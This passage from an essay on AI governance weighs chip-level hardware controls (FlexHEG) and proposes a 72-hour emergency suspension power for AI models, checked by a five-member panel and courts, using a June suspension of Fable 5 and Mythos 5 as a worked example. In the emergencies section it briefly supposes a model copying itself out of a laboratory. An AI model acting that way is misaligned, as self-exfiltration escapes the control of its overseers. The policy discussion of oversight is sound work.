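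FlexHEG would also miss many machines because existing chips lack it, and Gomes lists old hardware and civil liberties among the unsolved problems. Gomes also argues that chip controls don't make anyone accountable by themselves, and would need an international institution similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Personal computers are another gap. Stanger reports that laptops with a new chip from Nvidia and Microsoft can run a model with 120 billion parameters. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting very large training runs than to checking what people do with a finished model. They are still a research project, and should not be written into law until outsiders have tried hard to break the enclosure and failed.

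### What about emergencies?

If a model starts copying itself out of a laboratory, there is no time to wait for five reviewers, a tribunal and a quorum of states. This is the best argument for giving one person control, but it only justifies doing so for a short time. One person can hold the power to stop a model for three days, while other people hold the power to keep it off the market for three months.

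In other fields, US law already lets officials act at once on the condition that the action lapses unless someone else agrees to continue it. The Attorney General can approve some foreign-intelligence surveillance without a judge in an emergency, but must apply to a court within seven days. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days.

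The alternative is to let an emergency order stand until a later review overturns it. The company would then have to prove that the order was wrong, often without seeing the evidence, while its customers leave. Officials would also have a reason to delay the review. US presidents can declare national emergencies and renew them each year on their own, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

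An AI law could let a named official suspend a model for 72 hours. A five-member panel, on call at weekends as some judges are, would then have to confirm the order with at least three votes, and a court would review any suspension longer than two weeks. The official would publish the reasons within a month, with secret details removed, and couldn't issue a second order on the same facts. Any company could report a danger and suspend its own model, but no company could order the suspension of another's.

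Under those rules, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have lapsed on the evening of Monday 15 June unless the government had persuaded three panel members to extend it. It lasted until 30 June. The government would have had to spend the weekend preparing its case, but if its evidence was weak, users would have lost access for three days instead of 18.

A panel can still make the opposite mistake and restore a dangerous model because the evidence isn't ready. The law could allow a single extension of a few days with the consent of one panel member, a delay that seems reasonable when the danger is an epidemic. None of this works for a model whose weights are already public. For open models, any fast decision has to come before release, and a panel that meets every week would usually be fast enough.
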